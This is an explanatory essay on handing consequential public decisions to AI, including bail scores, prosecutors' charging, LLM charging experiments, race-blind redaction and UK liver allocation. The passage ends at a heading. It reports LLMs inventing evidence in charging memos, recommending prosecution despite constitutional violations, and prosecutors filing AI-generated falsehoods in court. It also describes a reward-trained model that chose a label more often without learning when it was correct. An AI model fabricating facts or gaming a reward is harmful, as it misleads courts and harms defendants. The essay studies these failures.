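# Delegating consequential public decisions to AI: prosecution, organ allocation, triage, constitutional review, and the case for reserving some decisions for humans

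## What is delegated, and to what kind of system

Public officials decide whether to prosecute, who receives a donor organ, which patient a doctor sees first and whether a law stands. These decisions can change or end a person's life, and some officials now make them after seeing an AI system's output. That output is a *recommendation* if a human may accept or reject it, whether it is a score, a ranking, a proposed action or a drafted memo. *Delegation* means giving the system the power to decide, either openly by rule or in practice, because officials nearly always follow what it recommends. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make a similar distinction in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper. They argue that dividing up work and assigning the parts becomes delegation once authority and responsibility are transferred too, which raises the question of who is accountable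 for the outcome. A *reserved decision* is one that a rule or a moral argument requires a human to make, however good the AI is.

### One decision from start to finish

Bail in the United States is a convenient example because many courts use a scoring tool whose formula is public. After an arrest, a judge or other judicial officer decides whether the person goes home until trial, and on what conditions. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed the tool, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and published the formula in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

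The first step in the decision is to gather the nine facts the PSA needs, including the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings. Somebody has to find these in court records, and a mistake here carries through to every later step.

Prediction comes next. The foundation's researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and assigned points to facts about a defendant for each of three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. For example, a thirty-year-old man arrested for shoplifting might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing last year. Under the 2016 formula he gets 4 out of 7 points for missing court (1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing), 5 out of 13 for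 a new arrest, and 2 out of 7 for a new arrest for violence. Another thirty-year-old man, who has no record but is accused by the police of a first-degree violent offence, gets 0, 0 and 2. A table converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and the violence total into a yes-or-no flag.

So the alleged shoplifter looks like the worse risk on two measures and an equal risk on the third. That prediction may well be right, but more data about past defendants would not settle whether the court should therefore put lighter conditions on the man accused of serious violence. That decision depends on how the court weighs the defendant's liberty against the safety of others, and the burden of monitoring against the harm of a missed hearing.

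With the PSA, a local committee does much of this weighing in advance. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from APPR, the initiative that supports courts using the tool, tells each jurisdiction to draw up a grid that matches scores to a presumed level of supervision. The committee usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and victim services staff. The guide reports that many jurisdictions let judges set a stricter level for a defendant with a violent charge and a clean record, whatever the score.

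The authorised act comes last, when the judicial officer signs an order. Only that order is binding. APPR's *How the PSA Works* states that the PSA "does not replace judicial discretion". Discretion here means an official's lawful freedom to choose among permitted outcomes. The grid does not cover detention, because it applies only after the judicial officer has decided, under state or federal law, to release the person.

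AI could search the records, compute the prediction, propose a level of supervision, or issue the order. Engineers have long divided automation into similar steps. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and asked whether and how far to automate each. For public decisions, it helps to divide the choosing step further, because a single number can easily combine a prediction with a value judgment.

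Values also enter the prediction through the choice of *target variable*, the quantity a model is built to predict. The PSA's "new criminal activity" scale counts arrests, so it leaves out undetected crimes by people on release and includes mistaken arrests. A court that wants to predict crime gets a forecast of arrests, and how closely arrests track crime depends on how the local police work.

### Three kinds of system

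The PSA in daily use is a fixed formula. Its weights came from past cases, but they are the same for every defendant, and a clerk could apply them by hand. The user can see every fact used and the points assigned, so a defence lawyer who finds that a missed hearing counted against the client was someone else's can show exactly how the error changed the scores. But the user cannot tell from the formula how well the scores fit local conditions. In the jurisdictions where researchers developed and validated the tool, people with the lowest score on both six-point scales succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but APPR warns that a court adopting it will not know the local rate until it has collected data.

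A statistical model trained on past cases may use many more facts, and combine them in ways that nobody can follow by hand. The official usually sees only a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person. Sometimes the official can't see more because the mathematics is too complex, and sometimes because the tool's owner withholds the details. COMPAS, another risk tool in American criminal justice, belongs to a private company. In a paper on bias, the pretrial services association NAPSA quotes researchers who complain that the company refuses to share the factors, the weights or the detailed validations. A judge who receives such a score can decide how much to trust it in general, but has little basis for deciding whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

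A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text. It can process the case file itself, including police reports, witness statements and statutes, and write a recommendation with supporting arguments. The user can check those arguments against the file, which is not possible with a bare score. But the arguments are part of the model's output, and they may not reflect what produced the recommendation.

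*How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, in The New Atlantis, illustrates the difficulty with a 2021 case from Albuquerque, in which someone in a car fired shots at a sheriff's deputy. According to the article, Claude and ChatGPT will each draft a fluent charging memo citing New Mexico statutes if given a news report of the incident. But one may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault, and each will probably invent evidence, such as body camera footage. The article names no model versions and gives no counts, so the example doesn't measure how often these problems occur, and newer models may invent less. The article's main objection, which would also apply to better models, is that an LLM leaves no audit trail showing which legal authorities governed its conclusion, so a prosecutor who adopts the memo cannot reconstruct how the LLM reached its recommendation.

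### When a recommendation becomes a decision

The formal distinction between a system that recommends and an official who decides may settle little about who decides in practice, as a dispute over a German loan shows. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

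The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that last point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also saw that the other reading would leave a gap, because the lender could not explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it, having officially decided nothing. Commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the doubtful part of the case was whether a score is a "decision", and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. It seems to follow that the same score could be mere advice if the bank using it often overrides it.

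SCHUFA's clients are private lenders, but the same drift can happen in a public office. The PSA is officially advice, but APPR cites a study in which judicial officers usually made decisions consistent with the grid, and it recommends keeping exceptions few so that they do not "overshadow the rule". This is reasonable, because a judge who departs from the grid on a whim treats like cases differently. But when exceptions are few, the committee that drew the grid has settled most ordinary cases before the judge sees them.

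An official keeps the decision by having the time, information and standing to depart from the system's recommendation, and by doing so when a case calls for it. If any of these is missing, the system's advice can become the decision. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, can have the same effect. A high rate of agreement does not by itself prove delegation, because an official who follows the system in 98 cases out of 100 may have stopped thinking, or may have checked all 100 and found two errors.

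### A ladder of human control

The degree of human control is how much of a decision a human performs or can change. Five rungs are enough for most purposes.

| Rung | How the case gets settled | If the official does nothing | Bail example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The official decides without AI output | Nothing happens | The judge reads the file and hears the lawyers |
| Human with advice | The official decides, with a recommendation as one input | Nothing happens | The judge also sees a risk score |
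| Human approval | The system proposes a complete outcome and the official accepts or rejects it | Nothing happens | The judge signs, or declines to sign, an order that software drafted |
| Human veto | The system's outcome takes effect unless the official stops it | The system's outcome stands | Software releases the defendant at five o'clock unless the judge objects |
| No human | The system's outcome takes effect and no official can intervene | The system's outcome stands | Software issues the order |

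The largest step is between approval and veto, because it changes what happens when the human does nothing. If an overworked judge must approve each order, the orders wait, but if the judge holds only a veto, they take effect without anyone having reviewed them.

Ladders like this one go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. For present-day AI agents, Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. One open problem the paper lists for the approver level is how to prevent "meaningless approvals" by users who have stopped paying attention. An office whose rules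 require human approval can therefore have much less human control in practice.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single ladder because it implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He argues that good design can increase both, as when a surgical robot lets a surgeon make finer cuts than an unaided hand could, and he proposes separate scales for automation and control. The objection has merit, since a judge with an excellent search tool may have more command of a case than a judge with a paper file. But the five rungs still work if they measure only who settles the case, not how much computing is done beforehand. They only describe who decides, and which rung a decision belongs on depends on what is at stake.

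### From weapons to public offices

The best-known phrase in this field, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the prospect of machines choosing whom to kill made the question urgent early. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British campaign group Article 36, called for such control over "individual attacks". Under its proposal, the operator must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, take a positive action to start the attack, and be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) later added that a person who merely presses a button when prompted by a computer does not meet this standard. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) described life-and-death determinations as a power that only humans had held until then. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch,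 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The phrase has meanwhile spread to medicine, driving and the courts without an agreed definition, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers were already dropping the words "individual attacks", which made it unclear what the human was supposed to control. States have not settled the matter for weapons either. In November 2026 a UN conference gave experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

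Civilian decisions offer more means of human control. The person affected is usually known, the official often has a legal duty to give reasons, and there is some route of appeal. EU data protection law, as the CJEU set it out in OQ's case, requires safeguards for automated decisions, including human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to challenge the outcome. These protections can be slow. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the judgment came in December 2023. An appeal that took this long would come too late to help a patient in an emergency department.

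### Four decisions

A charging decision determines which offence, if any, the state will accuse a suspect of. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo report in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that companies already sell LLM tools to draft potential charges and that some prosecutors' offices use AI to write charging documents. Organ allocation determines which waiting patient is offered a donor organ when one becomes available. Emergency triage sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care. In constitutional review, a court decides whether a law or official act is compatible with the constitution.

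All four kinds of decision can do grave harm when they go wrong, and all four involve scarce resources, whether organs, beds, or the hours of prosecutors and judges. Each also involves values on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether an organ should go to the patient who will die soonest without it or to the one who will live longest with it. Medical data can inform that choice, but making it also requires a value judgment.

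The four kinds of decision differ most obviously in the time available. A triage nurse has minutes and a transplant team has hours, while a prosecutor may have days or weeks and a constitutional court can take months. A rule that a human must study every file carefully would cause little difficulty for the court but could lead to deaths in the emergency department.

Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility and verifiability among the task features that matter for delegation, and the four decisions differ on both. A nurse can reassess a patient who is still in the waiting room. A prosecutor can drop a charge, though by then the suspect may have lost a job or spent weeks in jail. A later court can overrule a constitutional judgment, but the judgment governs everyone until then. Surgeons cannot take back a transplanted organ and give it to the next patient on the list.

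Triage decisions are the easiest to check later, because a patient the nurse rated as less urgent may visibly deteriorate within hours. After a transplant, doctors learn how the recipient fares, but not how the patient they passed over would have fared with the same organ. An acquittal does not show that the charge was wrong to bring, and a charge the prosecutor never brought leaves no verdict. Constitutional review has no such outcome to check against. Later judges may disagree with the ruling, but their view is another judgment on the same contested question.

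## Deciding whether to charge a suspect

In the United States a prosecutor usually decides whether to charge a suspect, usually starting from a police report. Pulvino and colleagues describe the common sequence. The prosecutor first checks that there is probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the suspect committed an offence, and that the police respected the constitution in any stop, search or arrest. A court may exclude evidence from an unlawful search, and some cases cannot proceed without it. If the case passes this check, the prosecutor gathers any missing evidence, then dismisses the case, sends the suspect to a diversion programme instead of ordinary prosecution, or files charges. Many offices ask the prosecutor to explain the choice in an internal memo, which may go to a supervisor.

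The check for legal sufficiency applies rules that a judge can later enforce, but prosecutors have much more freedom in the charging decision that follows. A prosecutor with probable cause can decide whether to prosecute and what to charge, according to a Supreme Court ruling quoted in *An Integrated Model of Prosecutor Decision Making*. The paper finds that prosecutors also make moral judgments about who defendants are and what motivates them. Professional guidance does little to narrow their choice. The American Bar Association asks for charges of "appropriate severity", while federal prosecutors are instructed to charge the most serious offence they can readily prove (Wright, Cain and Baughman, 2024, *Dimensions of Prosecutor Decisions*).

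### The choice of charge in Albuquerque

The 2021 shooting in Albuquerque shows what this discretion involves. A former trial attorney in the office that prosecuted the case co-wrote the account in The New Atlantis. According to early news reports, bullets hit the deputy's car several times, but the prosecutor found that none had. The deputy's dashboard camera recorded the sound of gunfire but did not show who fired. The driver escaped, and the police later identified and arrested him.

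The prosecutor could have charged attempted first-degree murder. In New Mexico that requires proof that the suspect wilfully and deliberately intended to kill and took a substantial step towards it, and courts have held that firing a weapon does not by itself prove that intent. The defence could have argued that the shots were warnings, that someone trying to kill from close range would not have missed, or that the noise came from fireworks or a backfiring engine. So the prosecutor instead charged aggravated assault on a peace officer, which carried a comparable sentence and did not require proof of intent to kill, and won a conviction.

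The law determines what each offence requires. A model with enough trial records might predict well whether jurors would believe the story about fireworks. But how much risk of acquittal to accept to pursue the more serious charge is a value judgment, and another prosecutor could reasonably have accepted more. The complaint and the indictment record none of this reasoning, so a model trained on such documents would learn which charge the office filed but not the reasons for choosing it.

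In the article's demonstration, Claude and ChatGPT worked from the news account, which was wrong about the hits on the car. A prosecutor who had read only that account might have leaned towards attempted murder too. A fairer test would give the chatbots the corrected file.

### How much prosecutors differ

An AI recommendation should be compared with what prosecutors decide unaided, and prosecutors disagree widely. For *Inside the Black Box of Prosecutor Discretion* (2022), Robertson, Wright and Baughman gave more than 500 prosecutors the same fictional case and the same list of offences. In the case, a 29-year-old man, drunk and upset about a break-up, shouted at people in a train station and asked them for money for a ticket. He had a knife and grabbed a woman's arm, but nobody was hurt.

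Reutter reports in *Study Examines the ‘Black Box’ of Prosecutorial Charging and Plea Bargaining Discretion* that 18 of the 542 respondents brought no charge. Almost 80 percent brought more than one, the average was about three, and the highest number was 11. Sixteen percent chose the only felony on the list. More than 70 percent wanted no jail time, while one respondent wanted two years. Some of the variation was tactical. One prosecutor admitted to habitually overcharging because charges are easy to drop later but hard to add. The researchers also varied the suspect's race and job (accountant or fast-food worker) between versions of the case, and found no effect on felony charges, jail or fines.

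Supervisors could even out such differences, but many never see the decision. Wright and colleagues report that 72 percent of the respondents worked in offices where the front-line prosecutor makes charging and plea decisions alone. About 46 percent had no internal guidelines for charging, and another 45 percent had guidelines they did not have to follow, so at most 9 percent had binding ones.

These numbers come from a 2017 survey that only 12 percent of the invited prosecutors completed, and a severe answer about a fictional suspect has no consequences for anyone. Even so, the answers varied enough to matter for AI. The New Atlantis article would require charging software to give the same result whenever the facts and rules are the same, and prosecutors as a group are nowhere near that standard. But their variation also makes it harder to build such software from past cases. A model trained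 to predict the charges prosecutors filed will learn their disagreements too, along with charges they filed only to have something to bargain away.

### An experiment with GPT-3.5

Pulvino and colleagues tested what happens when a lawyer asks an LLM for a charging memo. They took 20 real police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, all about arrests for low-level theft or drug offences. For each report they made 15 versions with a Black male suspect and 15 with a white male suspect, changing the name and stating the race.

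They then rewrote each report to include a legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency or procedural slip. Four were moderate, such as evidence that a court might find unreliable. The other eight were severe enough to undermine the whole case, such as the police identifying the wrong person.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model widely used at the time, received every version 30 times under each of four prompts. The user was either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and the prompt was either short or detailed. The detailed prosecutor's prompt asked the model to consider diversion and the office's limited resources. This produced over 140,000 memos, each with a score on a 100-point scale for how strongly the case favoured filing charges. Scores above 50 favoured filing. The averages below are approximate and based on the paper's regression coefficients.

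| Prompt | No planted flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer, detailed | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |
| Prosecutor, detailed | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Defence lawyer, short | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Prosecutor, short | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |

Under the detailed defence prompt, a minor or moderate flaw lowered the score by 4 to 6 points and a severe one by 35. Under the short prompts, the average score stayed above 50 even with a severe flaw. Scores differed by less than half a point by race, with white suspects scoring slightly higher.

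Some of the memos are worse than the averages suggest. In one report, the police stopped someone only for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, searched the person, and found one or two grams of crack cocaine. A competent prosecutor would expect a court to exclude the drugs, but the model's memo recommended prosecution, citing the seriousness of the offence and the public interest in prosecuting drug crimes. Of the memos that did mention a legal problem, 36 percent still recommended prosecution. The researchers conclude that the model sometimes weighed a constitutional violation against public safety, when it should have treated legality as a condition the case had to meet.

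The researchers call the overall pattern a "prosecutorial default bias", but part of their evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score may just be an accurate forecast. The short and detailed prompts for prosecutors also used different scales. The short prompt's scale ran to 10 and offered only filing or dismissal, so the difference in scores may not come from the amount of detail alone. No human prosecutors scored the same reports. In the train station survey, only about 3 percent of prosecutors declined to charge, so a model that nearly always recommends charging might not be far from ordinary practice.

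The planted flaws are better evidence, because each comparison uses the same report with and without the flaw. Offices can reasonably differ over whether to prosecute a $13 shoplifting case, which the model scored at 71, but not over whether to prosecute a person the police misidentified.

The paper suggests that the tilt comes from the training text, which contains many police reports, press releases and charging documents but little about dismissed cases. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The paper predicts that newer models will have their own defaults, and warns that a model that reads a report more closely might also pick up racial cues that GPT-3.5 missed.

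### Newer models on Chinese cases

A test from May 2026 gives a better idea of what recent models can do, though under Chinese law. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors, covering 190 charges, and asked seven models to predict each outcome from the facts, the evidence and the procedural history. A Chinese prosecutor can either prosecute or drop the case for one of three reasons: the evidence is insufficient, the law excludes liability (as with self-defence), or the suspect is guilty but does not need to be punished. The last reason involves the most discretion.

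The table shows F1 scores for five of the seven models, leaving out two smaller open-weight ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a given type and is mostly right when it assigns a case to that type.

| Model | Prosecute | Insufficient evidence | No liability in law | Guilty, punishment waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
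| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models are weak at applying legal exemptions and at discretion. The evidence is stronger for discretion. Most cases in the collection are prosecutions, and a few false positives can lower the F1 score for a rare type of case. In a smaller test of 100 cases, 25 of each type, Gemini's score on legal exemptions rose from 0.56 to 0.85, while its score on waived punishment rose only from 0.58 to 0.66. Neither mix of cases matches a real office's caseload, because Chinese authorities publish fewer of their decisions not to prosecute.

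The smaller test also bears on the default that Pulvino and colleagues found. A model that recommended prosecution every time would have an F1 of zero for non-prosecution. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.88, so these models can distinguish the two kinds of case, at least on these files. All three companies have since released stronger models.

But the task was easier than it would be in a prosecutor's office, because the facts came from documents that prosecutors wrote after they had decided, not from raw police reports. Legal experts removed sentences that gave the answer away, but the remaining facts were still ones the prosecutors had chosen to include. The benchmark also counts an answer as correct if it matches what the prosecutor did, so for discretionary decisions it measures agreement with the prosecutor rather than the quality of the decision.

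Lu and colleagues tried to correct this problem by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward whenever its answer matched the real decision. The model learned to choose waived punishment more often without learning when that answer was right. When cases of waived punishment made up 55 percent of the training set, the share of them it caught rose from 16 to 95 percent, but the share of its waived-punishment answers that were correct fell from 37 to 14 percent.

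In 2021, the press reported on an AI charging system in Shanghai, also in China. Lu and colleagues do not mention it in their review of earlier research on AI and prosecution, and they describe their own benchmark as the first for charging decisions. A published test of the Shanghai system on cases like those in their benchmark would be more useful than the press reports.

### What prosecutors' offices use AI for

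Companies sell AI to American prosecutors mainly as a way to save time on reading and writing. ProsecutionAI, a firm quoted by Pulvino and colleagues, offers first drafts of charges and memos and promises to "turn 1 day" of work "into 1 hour". Some offices also report using AI to analyse evidence. Much of the use may be informal, since a lawyer can open a consumer chatbot without asking anyone's permission, as The New Atlantis points out.

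Over two months in autumn 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed court documents containing falsehoods in four criminal cases after using generative AI to write or proofread them (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, CalMatters). One of the cases concerned a petition to release a man from jail. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court overturned a ruling that would have denied sanctions against the district attorney, and asked the appeals court to consider a deeper investigation. In August the appeals court appointed a judge to look into what happened and whether to impose sanctions.

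A former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases stated in a sworn declaration that her supervisor had urged staff to use AI although the office had no policy or training for it. She also said that junior lawyers worked with little or no oversight and that the supervisor would not let her report the mistakes to the court immediately. This is only her side, since she was defending herself against possible sanctions and the office did not immediately respond to CalMatters' request for comment. She added that she still cannot say for certain which errors were her own. If so, the office could not trace its mistakes even after admitting them.

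According to Johnson, these are among the few known cases in the country in which public prosecutors put AI falsehoods before a court. That may mean such errors are rare, or that few people catch them. The errors were in court filings, not in recommendations about whom to charge, but the same weakness would affect a charging memo. If neither the person who signs a draft nor a supervisor checks it against the file, an invented fact can go unnoticed. A charging memo may be riskier in one respect, because it usually stays inside the office, where no defence lawyer or judge can spot the error.

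The New Atlantis article proposes a more modest use. An office would first write down its charging standards, and software would then compare new and old cases with them and flag departures. The prosecutor would have to explain a flagged decision but could still make it. Few offices in the survey had binding guidelines, so most would have to write their standards first, which might improve consistency even without the software. The article also warns that junior prosecutors, who learn judgment by drafting memos and having them corrected, will learn less if AI does the drafting. The Nevada County case doesn't test that claim, but it would be unwise to test it in an office with little supervision.

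### Race-blind charging

In the best-documented use of AI in charging, the software removes details from police narratives but makes no recommendations. A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a narrative without people's names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, or descriptions of skin colour. Removing these by hand would be slow, so the state encouraged offices to use AI.

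Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, describe and test a free program called bc2 that they helped to develop. It converts the police report to text, and an LLM, GPT-4.1, picks out the narrative and replaces the forbidden details with neutral labels such as "Victim 3". The model has to use context, because "Will" may be a name or a verb, and "black" may describe a suspect or a car. If the output changes the rest of the text too much, the program rejects it and tries again, which guards against the model inventing or rewriting facts. The prosecutor then reads the redacted narrative and decides whether to charge.

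When the researchers asked California's 58 counties in early 2025, 29 said they used bc2, 17 used something else, 5 said they were not complying with the law and 7 did not answer. Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases that year.

Walia and colleagues tested the redaction on 1,067 police reports from across the country. A more capable model, GPT-5.5, looked for missed details, and the researchers used a sample of human checks to correct for its errors. In 3.3 percent of the narratives, bc2 had missed at least one item that the law requires it to remove. The program also hides places, such as addresses and neighbourhoods. With those included, the figure was 6.7 percent, down from 30 percent before the researchers fixed problems found in testing. For example, the early version often missed police shorthand such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement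 may be somewhat overstated, because they found the problems and measured the progress on the same reports. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7 percent of reports. Their figure may be lower because the test counted a single missed word as a failure, and because prosecutors may not notice or record every miss.

Even perfect redaction would leave clues to a suspect's race. The researchers had another LLM, Grok 4.3, rate how strongly various details in each of 1,445 narratives pointed to the suspect's race, and trained a statistical model on the ratings. They then tested how often the model could tell which of two suspects from the same county, one white and one non-white, was the non-white one. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. The model succeeded 82 percent of the time with the full narrative, 70 percent without the details that the law covers, and 63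 percent without the further details that bc2 removes. With only the offence and other basic facts that a prosecutor has to know, it succeeded 53 percent of the time. So the law leaves a good deal of information about race in the file, and the researchers suggest that California should also require offices to hide locations. These figures assume that the software misses nothing, and an experienced local prosecutor might guess better or worse than the model.

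How much this can help depends on how much race already affects charging, and the evidence on that is mixed. The train station survey found no effect. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) analysed real decisions in one large American jurisdiction and found that prosecutors charged Black people about as often as similar white people, assuming the data captured every relevant difference between the cases. But Pulvino and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Rehavi and Starr, which found that prosecutors were more likely to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences against Black defendants.

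Hiding race could also have drawbacks. Pulvino and colleagues cite research suggesting that some prosecutors, knowing that police bias affects the cases they receive, use their discretion to offset it. A prosecutor who cannot see race cannot do that. Walia and colleagues warn that where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor may assume that every unnamed suspect does, and treat them all more harshly. Their tests measure only what the redaction hides. The team had recently finished a randomised trial of its effect on charging decisions when their paper came out in September 2026, but the paper does not include the results.

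## Ranking patients for a donor organ

When a donor liver becomes available in the UK, software often ranks the waiting patients, and a surgeon then accepts or declines the organ for the patient at the top. Since March 2018, a statistical formula has produced this ranking for many adults who need a planned transplant.

There are practical reasons to have a computer rank the patients. Surgeons in the UK transplanted 874 livers from deceased donors in 2024/25, and the median wait for adults is about five months, according to National Health Executive. British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026) reports that 584 adults were on the active waiting list at the end of March 2025. Nobody knows when the next donor will die or which patients the liver will fit, and a donated liver usually keeps for only hours. A transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer an offer under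 *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that matches organs with patients. A committee could hardly compare hundreds of patients at seven hospitals in that time. With a ranking, staff also know whom to try next when a surgeon declines an offer.

### Urgency, benefit and equity

The sickest patient has the most urgent claim but may die soon even with a new liver. Giving the liver to the person who would live longest with it avoids that problem, but that person may be well enough to manage without it for years. *Transplant benefit* combines the two aims by ranking patients by how much longer they would live with the liver than without it.

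In 2013 the transplant service set up a working group to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared existing practice with ranking by need, utility and benefit. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life across the population.

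Equity is harder to fit into a single score, so the scheme handles part of it with separate rules. Super-urgent patients come first whatever their expected benefit, followed by a few other groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer. The score does not rank adults with conditions known as variant syndromes, so the software makes a random draw for each donor. There is a 90 percent chance that it offers the liver to patients in order of score, and a 10 percent chance that it offers it to patients with variant syndromes in order of waiting time. The 10 percent reflects these patients' share of new registrations.

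### How the score works

The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) is the difference between two predictions about one patient and one particular liver:

TBS = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. Among patients of a suitable blood group and weight, the one with the highest TBS gets the first offer.

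Each prediction comes from a regression model fitted to the records of earlier patients. The model starts from a survival curve, which gives the share of patients still alive on each later day, and raises or lowers it according to the patient's characteristics. The area under the curve up to day 1,826 is the number of days the patient is expected to live within those five years. For example, if half of a group died at once and the other half lived at least five years, the group's average would be 913 days.

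Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, count 28 donor and recipient variables in the score. The policy in force since October 2025 lists 22. Sixteen concern the patient and include age, blood tests of liver and kidney function, and the size of any tumour. The other six concern the donor and include age and cause of death.

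### Two invented patients

Suppose a liver would suit both Margaret, who is 62, and Daniel, who is 30. Margaret is likely to die within the year without a transplant. Daniel's blood tests suggest his disease is just as severe, but the model predicts that he would survive longer without one. The numbers below are invented.

| Expected years alive | Margaret, 62 | Daniel, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the liver | 4.4 | 4.4 |
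| Next five years, without it | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| **Benefit over five years** | **3.7 (about 1,350 days)** | **2.0 (about 730 days)** |
| Whole life, with the liver | 13 | 30 |
| Whole life, without it | 0.8 | 3 |
| **Benefit over a lifetime** | **12.2** | **27** |

The TBS ranks Margaret first, but a lifetime measure would rank Daniel first by a wide margin because it would count the decades he can expect to live after year five.

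There is still a case for giving Margaret this liver, because Daniel can probably wait and she cannot. Suppose another suitable liver will arrive in six months, and that Daniel has an 85 percent chance of living until then and Margaret a 50 percent chance. If Margaret gets the first liver, the expected total is her 13 years plus 85 percent of Daniel's 30, or 38.5 years. If Daniel gets it, the total is his 30 years plus half of Margaret's 13, or 36.5. So even someone who counts lifetime years could favour Margaret, provided Daniel gets the second liver. But by then other patients like Margaret may have joined the list, and each would outrank him in the same way. If he never reaches the top, this argument no longer justifies making him wait.

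### Younger patients

Real patients show much the same pattern. In 2024 researchers applied the formula to 1,808 people whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, along with representative synthetic data. The median TBS was 1,317 for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although both groups had equally severe liver disease on the usual measures.

Almost all of this gap comes from the prediction of survival without a transplant. The median prediction was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. With a transplant, the medians were 1,599 and 1,573 days. Narayanan and colleagues explain that these are so close because about 85 percent of recipients survive five years, and a count that stops at five years gives nearly everyone the same figure. A score designed to balance urgency against survival after surgery therefore ranks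 patients mostly by urgency.

The *target variable* is days alive within five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states a broader aim of more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The developers chose five years because those data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. Their reason was technical, but the choice also determined how to weigh young patients against old. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned that the limit would understate what younger patients stood to gain.

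How badly younger patients fare is less certain. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 can score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh results support the milder claim that many younger patients needed very severe disease before an offer became likely, while some older patients could reach that point with disease too mild to qualify for the list. These results are based on modelled priorities, not measured waiting times. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions of benefit inaccurate.

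Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies: collecting better data, adjusting the formula so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or removing age from the formula. They like the last least, though they think it might be the easiest to defend in public. Removing age would not lengthen the five-year horizon, so the score would still leave out most of what Daniel stands to gain.

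### Deaths on the waiting list

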